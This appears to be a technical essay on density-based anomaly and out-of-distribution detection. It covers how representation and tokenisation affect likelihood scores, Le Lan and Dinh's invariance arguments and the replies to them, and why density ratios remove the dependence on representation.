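Scoring by mass still uses a reference measure, the counting measure, which gives every possible bitmap size 1. So Bishop's reading of the density score as a comparison with a uniform density also applies here. The uniform alternative gives equal probability to each of the 256^3072 (about 10^7398) possible CIFAR-sized bitmaps. Ranking images by mass is equivalent to ranking them by the ratio of their probability under the model to their probability under this alternative.

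A random draw from all possible bitmaps looks like coloured static. Dauncey and colleagues provide a way to measure how far this is from ordinary images. They follow a snaking path through the pixels of an MNIST digit and add up the changes in brightness, with each pixel's brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The total is at most about 103 for every digit in the dataset, whereas it would average about 261 for static of the same size.

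In use, a detector is more likely to receive photographs of something else, or blank frames from a faulty camera. Single-colour images make up about one part in 10^7391 of all bitmaps, so the uniform alternative would almost never produce one. The model gives them far more probability. At the scores reported for the CIFAR-10 Glow, a single-colour image has a probability mass of around 10^−545, compared with around 10^−3200 for an average CIFAR-10 test image.

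This needn't be an error in the model. There may be so many possible dog photographs that each exact bitmap is extremely improbable, even if dog photographs as a group are common. Few bitmaps look like a blank frame. The same reasoning applies to the vet's dogs, but there are vastly more possible dog photographs than the ten breeds in that example.

### Tokens

Language models usually predict text in tokens rather than characters. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Each token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single byte. As PixelCNN does with pixels, the model predicts each token from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. The product shrinks as the text gets longer, so a detector that uses it would tend to flag a text just for being long. A common correction is to divide the total negative log-probability by the number of tokens.

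Dividing a text's negative log-probability by its number of tokens makes the score depend on the tokeniser. Suppose a model gives "hello" a probability of 1/1,024, which is a negative log-probability of 10 bits. If "hello" is one token, the score is 10 bits per token. If the tokeniser splits it into "he" and "llo", the score is 5. A detector with a threshold of 7 would flag the word only in the first case, although its probability is the same in both.

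The effect can be large in real comparisons. *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) compares a new tokeniser with a standard one. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, fell 13% on validation text, from 313 to 271, while bits per character improved by only 1%. The new tokeniser cuts text into slightly more pieces, which alone would have lowered perplexity by about 8% even if the probability of the text had not changed.

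### What dividing by bytes repairs

Most researchers therefore divide by the number of bytes in the original text. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) explains that the byte count depends only on the text, so it is the same for every tokeniser. In the example above, "hello" has five bytes and scores 2 bits per byte however it is tokenised. Two models whose probabilities match on every text now get the same score.

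The byte count still depends on how the file encodes its characters. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Hindi character takes three, while in UTF-16 both take two. Suppose a model gives an English message a negative log-likelihood of 1 bit per character and a Hindi one 1.8. In UTF-8 they score 1 and 0.6 bits per byte, so the English message looks more anomalous. In UTF-16 they score 0.5 and 0.9, so the order reverses even though neither message's probability has changed.

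Dividing by bytes also doesn't give untrained models with different tokenisers the same score. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, consider models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. These models' bits per byte vary with vocabulary size, and are lowest at about 24,000 tokens for English web text and at only 504 for Hindi. Tokenisers are built from data, and common strings become single tokens, so a uniform distribution over tokens favours common text and is a different reference from a uniform distribution over bytes. If a tokeniser instead cuts text into fixed-length blocks and includes every possible block, the score is always 8 bits per byte.

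Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can remove this head start while also giving equal scores to equal predictions and its best score only to the true distribution. Suppose the text comes from the first of two untrained models that make different predictions. The first model must score better than any model with other predictions, including one that uses the first tokeniser but makes the second model's predictions. That model must score the same as the second, so the two untrained models cannot have equal scores. This result applies to comparisons between models, whereas a detector compares texts under one model.

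### One string, several tokenisations

A string's probability is also hard to compute, because it is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell the string. If the vocabulary contains "hello", "he", "llo" and the single letters, several sequences spell "hello". *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number of such sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) describes computing the sum as NP-hard in general, though approximations exist.

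People usually score only the canonical sequence, the one the tokeniser produces. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that these scores can add up to less than 1 over all strings, because the model gives some probability, typically a small amount, to other sequences. The canonical score is therefore a lower bound on the string's total probability, and the missing share may vary from string to string.

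Even the full sum would depend on the tokeniser in a real model. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, prove that adding a word to the vocabulary would not change its probability if training always produced perfect models. To measure the effect in imperfect models, they compared candidate tokens on either side of a cut-off, since common tokenisers rank candidates and keep those above it. Candidates just above and just below the cut-off should be similar in other respects, so a jump in probability there is evidence of an effect. Having its own token made a string up to 17 times as probable in small models and about 2.7 times as probable in models with 850 million parameters.

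### Many strings, one meaning

Different strings can also mean the same thing. Many programs pass the same tests, and people can phrase a common request in thousands of ways, each of them rare. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that if a score on exact strings is best only for the true distribution, it must distinguish between two models that give each outcome the same total probability but divide it differently among the strings.

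Detectors that use language models on tables have a similar problem. *f-Divergence Self-Play for Tabular Anomaly Detection via Large Language Models* (2026) describes AnoLLM as turning each row into phrases of the form "column is value". The phrases for a row with ten columns can be arranged in over 3.6 million orders, so AnoLLM scores several orders and averages the negative log-probabilities. This makes the score less dependent on any one order, but the column names and the number of decimal places still affect it.

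## Whether a detector's verdict should be invariant, and whether it can be

A density detector's verdict on an image can change when the image is converted from RGB to HSV. This is a defect only if the verdict should stay the same, as Le Lan and Dinh argue it should. But their own constructions imply that, when there are two or more possible input values, a detector based only on the in-distribution can be invariant only if it gives every input the same verdict.

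### The argument from classification

The invariance principle is that, with unlimited data and model capacity, an anomaly detector's verdict should not change under any continuous invertible reparameterisation. Le Lan and Dinh reach it in four steps:

1. Being an outlier is a property of the object, not of the numbers that record it. The lens, the lighting and the sensor all affect the numbers in a photograph of a dog, but they don't affect whether the dog is unusual.
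2. An invertible map keeps all the information about the object. Anything one could work out from the RGB values, one could also work out from the HSV values by converting them back first.
3. The ideal classifier therefore gives the same answers in both representations. Suppose the task is to decide whether a point is more than one unit from the origin. In Cartesian coordinates the rule is that the squares add up to more than 1, and in polar coordinates it is that r exceeds 1. Both rules pick out the same points.
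4. Anomaly detection also sorts objects into two classes, so the ideal anomaly detector should give the same answers in both representations too.

Le Lan and Dinh point out that people have trained classifiers on JPEG data and even on encrypted images, without changing the labels. They also observe that work on density-based detection rarely justifies its choice of representation, which suggests that researchers already assume the choice doesn't matter. They include the condition about unlimited data because a good representation can help a network learn from limited data, an advantage they think should disappear in the limit.

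The invariance principle may not extend from classification to anomaly detection. A classifier trains on labels, which stay the same when the representation changes, so with enough labelled HSV images it can learn the HSV version of the rule. An anomaly detector usually trains on unlabelled in-distribution data, so nothing in its training data stays fixed when the representation changes. Even if the ideal verdict is invariant, such a detector may be unable to achieve that invariance.

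### Three maps that defeat a perfect density model

Le Lan and Dinh give three constructions, all of which require that the detector has the exact density and that this density is positive everywhere in a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points).

The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement gives every point the same density. It replaces the first coordinate with its percentile, the fraction of the distribution that lies below it, then the second with its percentile among points that share the same first coordinate, and so on. The Jacobian matrix is triangular, and its determinant is the product of the conditional densities, which is p(x). The new density is p(x) divided by this determinant, so it is 1 throughout the unit cube. Every point then has the same density score and a typicality score of zero. The objects themselves have not changed, so any outliers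 among them remain.

Proposition 1 in the paper is that one can give each point almost any density one likes. Let s(x) be a continuous function that always stays above some positive number. The map leaves every coordinate alone except the last, which becomes

z_D = ∫ p(x_1, …, x_(D−1), t) / s(x_1, …, x_(D−1), t) dt, from t = 0 to t = x_D

This stretches volume by p(x)/s(x), so the new density is p(x) divided by p(x)/s(x), which is s(x).

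For example, take a single normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and let s(x) = 1 + x². The new density is 1 at x = 0 and 10 at x = 3, so it rises towards the extremes. It can be this high because the map squeezes the whole line into an interval about 0.66 long. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the distribution, Bishop's recipe now flags only the most central values, those between about −0.063 and 0.063.

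Such a map would change only one of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. Replacing pixels with a few meaningful features wouldn't remove the problem, because one can rescale the features in the same way.

One might hope to prevent this by fixing the distribution in advance. Many representation-learning methods do so by training a network to map the data to a standard Gaussian. Proposition 2 shows that this isn't enough in two or more dimensions. For any two points inside the region, some continuous invertible map leaves the overall distribution exactly as it was but makes the two points trade places. The construction has four steps:

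1. Convert the distribution to a uniform one with the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement.
2. Stretch the cube at right angles to the line between the two points, until a ball centred on their midpoint can contain both.
3. Rotate the contents of the ball. At the two points' distance from the centre the rotation is a half-turn, which exchanges them. Further out it gets smaller, and it reaches zero at the ball's surface.
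4. Undo the stretching and the rearrangement.

The rotation preserves volume, so the distribution inside the ball stays uniform. After the last step, the density function is the same as at the start, but the inlier and outlier have swapped coordinates and therefore densities.

Nobody stores photographs this way. The propositions show that an exact density and an invertible map don't guarantee a sensible verdict, but not how often ordinary representations lead to bad ones.

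### White specks and grey specks

The example of white specks among near-black pixels, which came up earlier for discrete data, involves no contrived map. Le Lan and Dinh drew 15,625 pixels from a known distribution over ordinary RGB values and arranged them in a square picture. Each of the three kinds of pixel is spread evenly over a cube in colour space:

| Pixels | Share of the distribution | Volume of the cube | Density |
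|---|---|---|---|
| Near-black | 99.89% | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| White | 0.10% | 1 | 0.001 |
| One dark grey | 0.01% | 1 | 0.0001 |

The picture should contain about 16 white pixels and one or two grey ones. As with probability masses, the density score accepts the conspicuous white pixels and flags the grey ones. The typicality score does the same.

The paper misprints the white share here as α = 1001^−3, or about one in a billion, before a small adjustment for the grey pixels. White and near-black have equal density only if α = (1 − α)/1000, so α must be 1/1001. With the printed value, white would have the lowest density of the three, and the picture would almost certainly contain no white pixels.

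The example is good evidence that low density in RGB can differ from what people mean by an anomaly, even with a perfect model. It is weaker evidence for the invariance principle, because the human judgement also depends on a representation. White specks stand out on black because they are much brighter. If an invertible map sent white to a value near black and a screen displayed the new values as colours, nobody would notice the specks.

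### Why a fully invariant score must be constant

Proposition 2 has a further consequence. The following is a derivation from it, not a result that Le Lan and Dinh state.

Let S(P, x) be an OOD score that depends only on the in-distribution P and the point x. Write P_f for the distribution after a map f. If the score is invariant, then S(P, x) = S(P_f, f(x)) for every continuous invertible f. Now take any two points a and b, and let f be the map that exchanges them without changing the distribution. Then P_f = P and f(a) = b, so

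S(P, a) = S(P_f, f(a)) = S(P, b)

Since a and b could be any two points inside the region, every point in it gets the same score, so a detector based on this score must flag all of them or none.

The score can't depend on the training data either. The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement turns every distribution of this kind into the same uniform one, so the constant has to be the same for all of them. More data or a better density model wouldn't help, because the result holds even when the detector is given P exactly.

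### The exception in one dimension

When the data are one-dimensional, a continuous invertible map must be either increasing or decreasing, so it cannot swap two points while leaving the points around them in place. The only such maps that preserve the distribution are the identity and the map that swaps opposite percentiles, such as the 10th and the 90th. An invariant score must therefore be equal at opposite percentiles, but it can otherwise vary.

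The two-sided tail probability is such a score:

2 · min(F(x), 1 − F(x))

Let F(x) be the fraction of the distribution below x. An increasing map doesn't change F(x), and a decreasing one swaps it with 1 − F(x), so the smaller of the two stays the same. The two-sided tail probability is twice that smaller value, so it doesn't change either. In the earlier example with a normal variable X and Y = exp(−X), the density score flagged x = 3 only in X and x = −1.8 only in Y. Their two-sided tail probabilities are 0.003 and 0.072 in both representations, so a detector that flags tail probabilities below 0.05 flags x = 3 and accepts x = −1.8 in both.

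But invariance doesn't determine which percentiles to flag. Subtracting the tail probability from 1 gives another invariant score, which treats the median as the most anomalous value. The tail probability can also miss anomalies. Suppose the data come from an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1, centered at −5 and +5. Almost no data lie near 0, yet the tail probability at 0 is 1, the highest possible. A density score would flag 0, at least in this representation.

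### What else a detector needs

In two or more dimensions, then, an informative detector needs something besides the in-distribution and the point, or it has to give up some of the invariance. There are several options:

- A second distribution. A map that exchanges two points without changing the in-distribution will usually change the other distribution, so comparing the two can tell the points apart. Density ratios make this comparison.
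- Labels. If some training examples are known anomalies, they remain anomalies after any change of representation.
- A model family. The set of distributions that a model can express, and the way its parameters move between them, contain structure that a single distribution lacks.
- A smaller set of allowed maps. If only linear maps count as mere changes of representation, for example, then the map that exchanges two points is not one of them.

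All of these bring in knowledge or assumptions that unlabelled in-distribution data cannot supply.

### The objection that the principle is too strong

Reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rejected an earlier version of Le Lan and Dinh's paper, which later appeared in the journal *Entropy*. *The hidden assumptions and pitfalls of density based anomaly detection* (Abu Zaid, 2022), an essay for appliedAI, reports that the reviewers welcomed the challenge to current practice but mostly did not accept the invariance principle. Shell No5's blog post *Anomaly Detection and Invertible Reparameterizations* (2020) also suggests that the principle may be too strong. According to the post, full invariance is unlikely to offer much over a method that works well in some representations and fails in others. The post proposes invariance only under a problem's known symmetries, such as rotations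 of a system of particles.

Abu Zaid sides with the reviewers and supports them with a story. Some scientists know that a particle's state is a number between 0 and 1, and that all states are equally common except in one of n equal intervals, where the density is half as high. They want to find that interval, but they can't measure a state directly. They can only compare two particles to see which has the higher state, so they compare each particle with many others and record the fraction that have a lower state.

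That fraction is the particle's percentile, and percentiles are uniformly distributed wherever the interval is. The scientists could collect data forever without learning the interval's position.

This is a problem for any invariant algorithm. The recorded data look the same in all n cases, so the algorithm must flag the same percentiles in each. Because it is invariant, it must flag the corresponding states even when it is given the states themselves. Averaged over the possible positions, at most 2/n of the length it flags can lie in the right interval, which is 2% if there are 100 intervals. A simple histogram of the states would find the interval easily.

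An invertible map keeps all the information only for someone who knows the map. The scientists in the story could turn percentiles back into states only if they knew the distribution of states, which is what they are trying to discover. A detector trained on converted data has the same problem, whereas a classifier could learn the right rule from labels without knowing the map.

The appliedAI essay generalizes the story. It shows that, in the limit of infinite data, an invariant algorithm must choose a set of outliers in the unit cube before seeing any data, then map that set back through the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement. In one dimension, this means choosing some percentiles in advance. In two or more dimensions, the derivation above gives a stricter condition, which is that an invariant set must contain either all of the cube's interior points or none of them.

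Le Lan and Dinh could accept all of this. They might say that if no detector can satisfy the principle using in-distribution data alone, then such data don't settle what counts as an outlier, and people who use density scores have been relying on something else. Abu Zaid concludes instead that it is unreasonable to demand what no algorithm can do. However, his story assumes that low density on the original scale makes a particle anomalous. Someone who doubts that any scale is privileged would want a reason for this assumption, though the scientists in the story have one, because they know how the states are distributed.

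Abu Zaid agrees that the definition of the problem should be invariant. He suggests describing the data as a mixture of ordinary inputs and anomalies, each with its own distribution, and asking for the probability that a given input is an anomaly, which doesn't depend on the representation. So the disagreement is about whether to expect the same invariance from an algorithm that has never seen an anomaly.

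### When density scoring is sound

The mixture also gives conditions under which a plain density score is reasonable. Abu Zaid lists three common assumptions about anomalies. They are outlying (they don't overlap too much with ordinary inputs), sparse (they are rare) and diffuse (they aren't too concentrated in any one place). If a fraction ε of inputs are anomalies, Bayes' theorem gives

P(anomaly | x) = ε · p_out(x) / ((1 − ε) · p_in(x) + ε · p_out(x))

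When p_out is roughly constant, this probability depends only on p_in(x) and rises as p_in(x) falls, so the density score ranks inputs correctly.

For instance, suppose ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while 1% of inputs are anomalies spread evenly between −10 and 10. The probability that an input is an anomaly is about 0.1% at x = 0, 10% at x = 3 and 79% at x = 4.

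Those probabilities stay the same if we convert both densities to Y = exp(−X), but the anomalies are not evenly spread in Y, where their density is 0.05/y. Assuming an even spread in Y would be a different claim about the anomalies and would give different probabilities. Whether anomalies are diffuse depends on the representation, and so does the case for using a density score.

Standard image benchmarks can badly violate this assumption. When the MNIST digits serve as the unfamiliar data, for example, they are far from diffuse, because they occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images.

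Le Lan and Dinh conclude that density scoring rests on strong, usually unstated assumptions, and they ask people to state them. They don't claim that it never works. Abu Zaid states such assumptions in his three conditions, and he credits their paper with making him reconsider them. Both positions lead to much the same advice, that anyone building a detector should say what the anomalies are likely to be and why density in the chosen representation should reveal them.

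### Every detector has blind spots

A separate result, which doesn't depend on changes of representation, also shows that a detector needs assumptions about the anomalies. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for essentially any score, there is some other distribution that the score cannot distinguish from the in-distribution, even if the in-distribution is known exactly.

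A detector's score reduces each input to one number, and many inputs share the same number. One can therefore create an OOD distribution by moving in-distribution probability among inputs with equal scores, which leaves the frequency of each score unchanged. The detector then flags in-distribution and OOD inputs equally often at every threshold, so its AUROC is 0.5.

One example starts from a two-dimensional normal distribution centred at the origin, with variance 1 in each direction, so the density depends only on distance from the origin. Moving each sample onto a diagonal line through the origin, while keeping its distance from the origin the same, turns the round cloud of points into a line but leaves each point's density under the original distribution unchanged. Neither a density score nor a typicality score, which is calculated from the same densities, can detect this change one point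 at a time.

This result applies to density ratios too. A ratio works best against the alternative in its denominator and can fail against others. Every detector therefore misses some kinds of OOD input. This is less severe than the derivation about invariant scores, because a detector may still catch the kinds that matter in practice, while a constant score catches none.

### Estimation error and the house numbers

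Zhang and colleagues agree with Le Lan and Dinh that detectors need assumptions about anomalies, but they think the house-number result occurs because the fitted densities are wrong. They consider it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, meaning roughly that no input can come from both distributions. They wouldn't expect to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples. If so, the true CIFAR-10 density at every house number is zero, and a model that assigns house numbers a high density is wrong.

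On this assumption, a perfect density model would work in any representation. A change of representation can multiply a density by a huge factor, but zero stays zero, so an input outside the support can't rank above one inside it. This is Zhang and colleagues' direct answer to Le Lan and Dinh. The derivation above doesn't apply here because it assumed a positive density everywhere. Whether an input lies inside the support depends only on the in-distribution and the input, and it is invariant without being the same for every input.

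A small error can make a model assign higher probability to house numbers than to photographs. Suppose there are a million equally common photographs and 10,000 images of house numbers that should have probability zero. If the model moves 1% of the total probability to the house numbers, each of them gets a probability of 10^−6, while each photograph drops from 10^−6 to 0.99 × 10^−6. Every house number is then more probable than every photograph, but the average log-probability of the photographs has fallen by only about 0.01 nats. With just 100 house numbers, moving 0.01% would be enough, and the average would fall by about 0.0001 nats. Test scores and generated samples would probably not reveal the mistake.

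Zhang and colleagues add that maximum-likelihood training heavily penalises a model for giving too little probability to the data, but only mildly for giving some probability to other inputs. They trained a PixelCNN++ with an additional term that lowered its probabilities for chosen OOD images, and found that its probabilities for familiar images could remain high. Evidently such a model can fit the familiar images well without favouring the unfamiliar ones, but ordinary training doesn't produce this result. This is decent evidence that the reversal comes partly from architecture and training, though it doesn't establish that the true density at house numbers is zero.

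Even if a model's estimation error is the underlying cause of a detector's failure, the representation can affect whether that error matters. If the model wrongly assigns a small probability ε to a region of volume v, the average density there is ε/v, and v depends on the representation. An error that gives house numbers a higher density than photographs in RGB might therefore not do so in another encoding.

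### Whether the supports overlap

Le Lan and Dinh assume instead that the density is positive for every possible input, partly because deep density models spread some probability over the whole space. They concede that CIFAR-10 and SVHN could be considered disjoint, but argue that even slight Gaussian noise would make them overlap and that geometric intuition is unreliable in so many dimensions.

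The reply about noise is enough for their propositions but doesn't explain the house-number result. Suppose a house number differs from every possible CIFAR-10 photograph by at least 20 brightness levels in each colour value, and the noise has a standard deviation of one level. The noise would have to produce a 20-standard-deviation error in all 3,072 values at once, which would lower the image's log-density by about 289 bits per dimension. The colour conversions discussed earlier shifted images by only a few bits per dimension. An exact density model would therefore still rank the house number far below the photographs under any of those conversions, and only a much more extreme map could reverse the order.

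Any real overlap has to come from the photographs. CIFAR-10 contains trucks, and a close-up of a truck might show a painted number. We can't determine from the dataset's 60,000 images whether the "true" CIFAR-10 distribution includes such pictures, and Zhang and colleagues say outright that their assumption of disjoint supports is untestable.

They support it indirectly, by arguing that overlap has implausible consequences. If the supports overlap, a wrong model can detect OOD inputs better than a perfect one. To demonstrate this, they treated a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution, drew 40,000 images from it, and trained another Glow on those images for only 50 epochs. The new model fitted the "true" distribution imperfectly, with 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the original, but it was better at detecting photographs of celebrities, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

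When the supports overlap, the best possible test compares the in-distribution density with the density of the OOD inputs. A perfect model of the in-distribution provides only the first of these, so an error in the right direction can improve detection. The experiment is therefore compatible with Le Lan and Dinh's view that a perfect density model doesn't guarantee good detection.

Their objection to typicality is more persuasive. When a coin lands heads 75% of the time, typical long sequences of tosses have about 75% heads. A sequence of all heads isn't typical, although it is the most probable single sequence. The usual reason for rejecting it is that the typical sequences form a small set with nearly all the probability. But if we replace one typical sequence in that set with all heads, the new set is just as small and slightly more probable. So the set's small size and high probability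 don't justify rejecting all heads, and a defender of typicality needs another reason.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Artificial images could help settle the dispute, which real photographs can't do because nobody knows their true density. One could write a program that draws images by a known random process, so that their density is exactly computable, and then prepare one set of unfamiliar images that the program could never produce and another that it could produce only rarely. One would then score all the images in both RGB and HSV, using the exact density and a trained model's density.

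If the exact density works in both codes but the trained model fails, the cause is estimation error. If the exact density works in only one code, the cause is the representation. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with two Glows was a partial version of this test, comparing a known density with an estimated one. But it used a single representation, and a Glow gives every image a positive density, so overlap was guaranteed.

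An easier experiment would be to train the same kind of model on CIFAR-10 in RGB, HSV and light intensities, and compare how well each detects house numbers. This would measure how much the representation matters in practice, but it wouldn't rule out estimation error, because probability that a model wrongly assigns outside the training distribution also has different densities in different representations.

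## Why dividing by a second density removes the dependence

When the data have two or more dimensions, a detector that uses only the in-distribution and a point cannot be both invariant and informative. Adding a second distribution makes it possible to be both. A density ratio divides the in-distribution density p by the density q of a background distribution at the same point, and the detector flags the point if the ratio is low. The background distribution is a guess about what the outliers look like. For a fixed background distribution, the ratio at a given point is the same in every representation.

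### The cancellation

Let f be a reparameterisation with Jacobian matrix J_f. The change-of-variables formula applies to both densities:

p_Y(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J_f(x)|

q_Y(f(x)) = q_X(x) / |det J_f(x)|

The determinant is the same number in both lines, so dividing the first by the second removes it:

p_Y(f(x)) / q_Y(f(x)) = p_X(x) / q_X(x)

In the earlier example, X followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y was exp(−X). If the background is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, the density ratio at x is 2 · exp(−3x²/8).

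| x | p in X | q in X | p in Y | q in Y | Ratio in X and in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.242 | 0.176 | 0.089 | 0.065 | 1.37 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.199 | 0.399 | 0.199 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.176 | 0.658 | 0.479 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.894 | 0.45 |

The density in Y does not distinguish x = 0 from x = 2, but the ratio does. A threshold on the ratio that accepts 95% of in-distribution data accepts x between −1.96 and 1.96 in both representations. It therefore flags x = 3 and accepts x = −1.8 in both, whereas the density score's result for each point depended on the representation.

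The background must be a distribution over objects, so its density has to be converted along with the data's for the cancellation to work. If someone working in Y applied the formula for a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4 directly to the values of y, the ratios at x = 0 and x = 2 would be 2.27 and 2.00 instead of 2.00 and 0.45. Half of the background's probability would also fall on negative values, which y cannot take.

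If two networks trained on RGB files define p and q, converting both distributions to HSV leaves their ratio unchanged, even if the densities are inaccurate. Training two new networks on HSV files can change the ratio, because it produces two new distributions whose errors need not cancel. The ratio can also change under an encoder that discards information.

### The ratio without any volume

The in-distribution density is the limit of P/μ, a small region's probability divided by its volume, and the background density is the limit of Q/μ. In the ratio of the two, μ drops out:

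p/q = dP/dQ = limit of P(region)/Q(region)

This ratio divides one probability by another, so it contains no volume. Le Lan and Dinh attribute an ordinary density's dependence on representation to its denominator, because the volume measure differs between one representation and another. The ratio's denominator is a region's probability under Q, which is the same in both representations.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, make the same point in a remark about distributions that have no density relative to each other. The ratio of their densities is the same under any auxiliary measure that gives both distributions a density, such as the average of the two.

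The same definition applies to discrete data, such as the vet's records from earlier, in which 66% of patients were cats, 30% dogs and 4% tortoises. Suppose the vet wants to catch records sent by mistake from another clinic, whose patients are 50% cats, 40% dogs and 10% tortoises. Dividing the vet's share by the other clinic's gives a ratio of 0.75 for dogs and 0.4 for tortoises. If each of ten breeds makes up a tenth of the dogs at both clinics, splitting "dog" into breeds gives each breed a ratio of 3%/4%, which is still 0.75, so the split no longer makes dogs look more anomalous than tortoises. If the mix of breeds differs between the clinics, the ratio will vary by breed, as it should, because breed is then evidence about which clinic a record came from.

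### Choosing a background is choosing a representation

The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement, which made the in-distribution uniform, can also make the background uniform. Its Jacobian determinant is then q(x), so in the new representation the background has density 1 throughout the unit cube and the in-distribution has density p(x)/q(x). An ordinary density score in this representation is therefore the density ratio. In the example, the map is u = Φ(x/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The in-distribution's density in u is 2.00 at x = 0 and 0.45 at x = 2.

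The reverse also holds. Take any representation y = f(x) whose possible values fill a region of finite volume V. A uniform distribution there has density 1/V, and in the original representation its density is q_X(x) = |det J_f(x)|/V. Substituting this into the change-of-variables formula gives

p_Y(f(x)) = (1/V) · p_X(x) / q_X(x)

The factor 1/V is the same for every point, so it does not affect the ranking. Every density score is therefore a density ratio whose background is uniform in the representation the detector happens to use. This equivalence follows from Le Lan and Dinh's formulas, although they do not state it.

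No uniform probability distribution exists on a region of infinite volume, but the score still implies where outliers are relatively more likely. For Y = exp(−X), the implied background in X is proportional to exp(−x), which gives x = −1.8 about 120 times the weight of x = 3. This is why the density score in Y flagged x = −1.8 and accepted x = 3.

Two representations imply the same background if they are related by a rotation or any other map that preserves volume. They also give the same density scores, so the background still captures every difference between representations that affects those scores.

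I think this equivalence is the best way to understand the remedy. The ratio still requires a choice, but it replaces a choice of coordinates with a claim about outliers, which is much easier to discuss. One can ask whether dark images are likely to turn up, or collect some examples, but it is less clear how one would argue that HSV is the right coordinate system. Still, as the appliedAI essay points out, a good reference distribution can be very hard to specify, because people rarely know everything that happened to their data before it reached them.

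### What "uniform" means in RGB and in HSV

The simplest second density is a uniform one, and Bishop reads the density score as a comparison with it. Dividing every density by the same constant doesn't change the ranking. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, interpret the constant as meaning that outliers are spread over a large area. Steinwart and colleagues observe that many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly assume a uniform reference. In their framework, the reference distribution and the threshold together define what counts as anomalous, so users of these methods can choose only the threshold.

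A uniform distribution over RGB colours is not uniform over HSV colours. The conversion factor of 6MC found earlier equals 6V²S, where V is the value and S the saturation, so a background with density 1 in RGB has density 6V²S in HSV. It strongly favours bright, saturated colours. A uniform distribution in HSV has far more dark and greyish pixels:

| Pixels with | Share if uniform in RGB | Share if uniform in HSV |
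|---|---|---|
| Value below 0.5 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Value below 0.1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Saturation below 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| Value and saturation both below 0.1 | 0.001% | 1% |

These differences multiply over the pixels of an image. If the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-sized image are independent, the probability that they are all below 0.1 is 10^−3072 under the first background and 10^−1024 under the second.

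The better background depends on the fault one wants to catch. A covered lens produces dark frames, which are more probable under the HSV background than under the RGB background. Random errors in the stored RGB numbers would produce something close to the RGB background. Someone with HSV files can still use the RGB background by dividing the HSV density by 6V²S, which recovers the RGB density.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

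Using a ratio also has an advantage unrelated to representation. If the outliers follow q, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other test detects more of them than thresholding the ratio does at the same false-alarm rate.

Let A be the region that the ratio flags, where p/q is below a threshold λ, and let B be any other region with the same probability under P, and hence the same false-alarm rate. The points that A and B share don't affect the comparison, and the parts they don't share have equal probability δ under P. In the part of A outside B, q is greater than p/λ, so the probability under Q is at least δ/λ. In the part of B outside A, q is at most p/λ, so the probability under Q is at most δ/λ. A therefore catches at least as many outliers as B.

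In the running example, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the ratio detects about 33% of outliers drawn from the background, and the density score in Y detects about 24%. A detector that flags the most central 5% of values detects only 2.5%.

Zhang and Wischik note that the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC, because the lemma holds at every false-alarm rate. A reparameterisation changes neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate, since both are probabilities of regions, so the best test cannot depend on the representation except in how it breaks ties.

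The guarantee disappears if the outliers follow some other distribution. Zhang and Wischik consider outliers with the same mean as the in-distribution but a much smaller variance. If their standard deviation is 0.1, the ratio with the wide background above detects practically none of them at a 5% false-alarm rate, because they are all close to zero. At the same false-alarm rate, a ratio with the correct narrow background flags values between about −0.063 and 0.063 and detects 47% of the outliers.

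Narrow outliers also have a higher average density than the in-distribution, and SVHN varies less than CIFAR-10, so Zhang and Wischik regard the SVHN result as expected rather than paradoxical. They distinguish OOD detection, meaning the detection of inputs from a specified other distribution, from outlier detection, for which they consider low density an entirely reasonable criterion. I agree more with their view of OOD detection than with their view of outlier detection, because whether a point has low density depends on the representation, so the density score needs a justification in both cases.

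The density ratio that optimally separates two distributions can identify an input as foreign without indicating whether the classifier will get it wrong. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that this ratio does not depend on the prediction task or on how errors are counted. They compared fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty on datasets in which several people had labelled each input, and found that OOD detection ranked the methods in a largely different order than a test of how well they find avoidable errors.

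### How probable it is that an input is an anomaly

Abu Zaid's mixture of ordinary inputs and anomalies is known as Huber's contamination model. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula given earlier by ε · q(x), where ε is again the fraction of anomalies and q is their density, shows that the posterior probability of an anomaly depends on the input only through the ratio:

P(anomaly | x) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − ε)/ε) · p(x)/q(x))

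A lower ratio always means a higher probability that the input is an anomaly, whatever the fraction ε of anomalies is. One can therefore rank inputs without knowing ε, although the threshold depends on it.

With ε = 1% and the background from the example, the probability of an anomaly is 0.5% at x = 0, 2.2% at x = 2, 13% at x = 3 and 67% at x = 4. It passes 50% at about x = 3.76. The threshold that gives 5% false alarms is much lower, at 1.96, and only about 6% of the inputs it flags would be anomalies.

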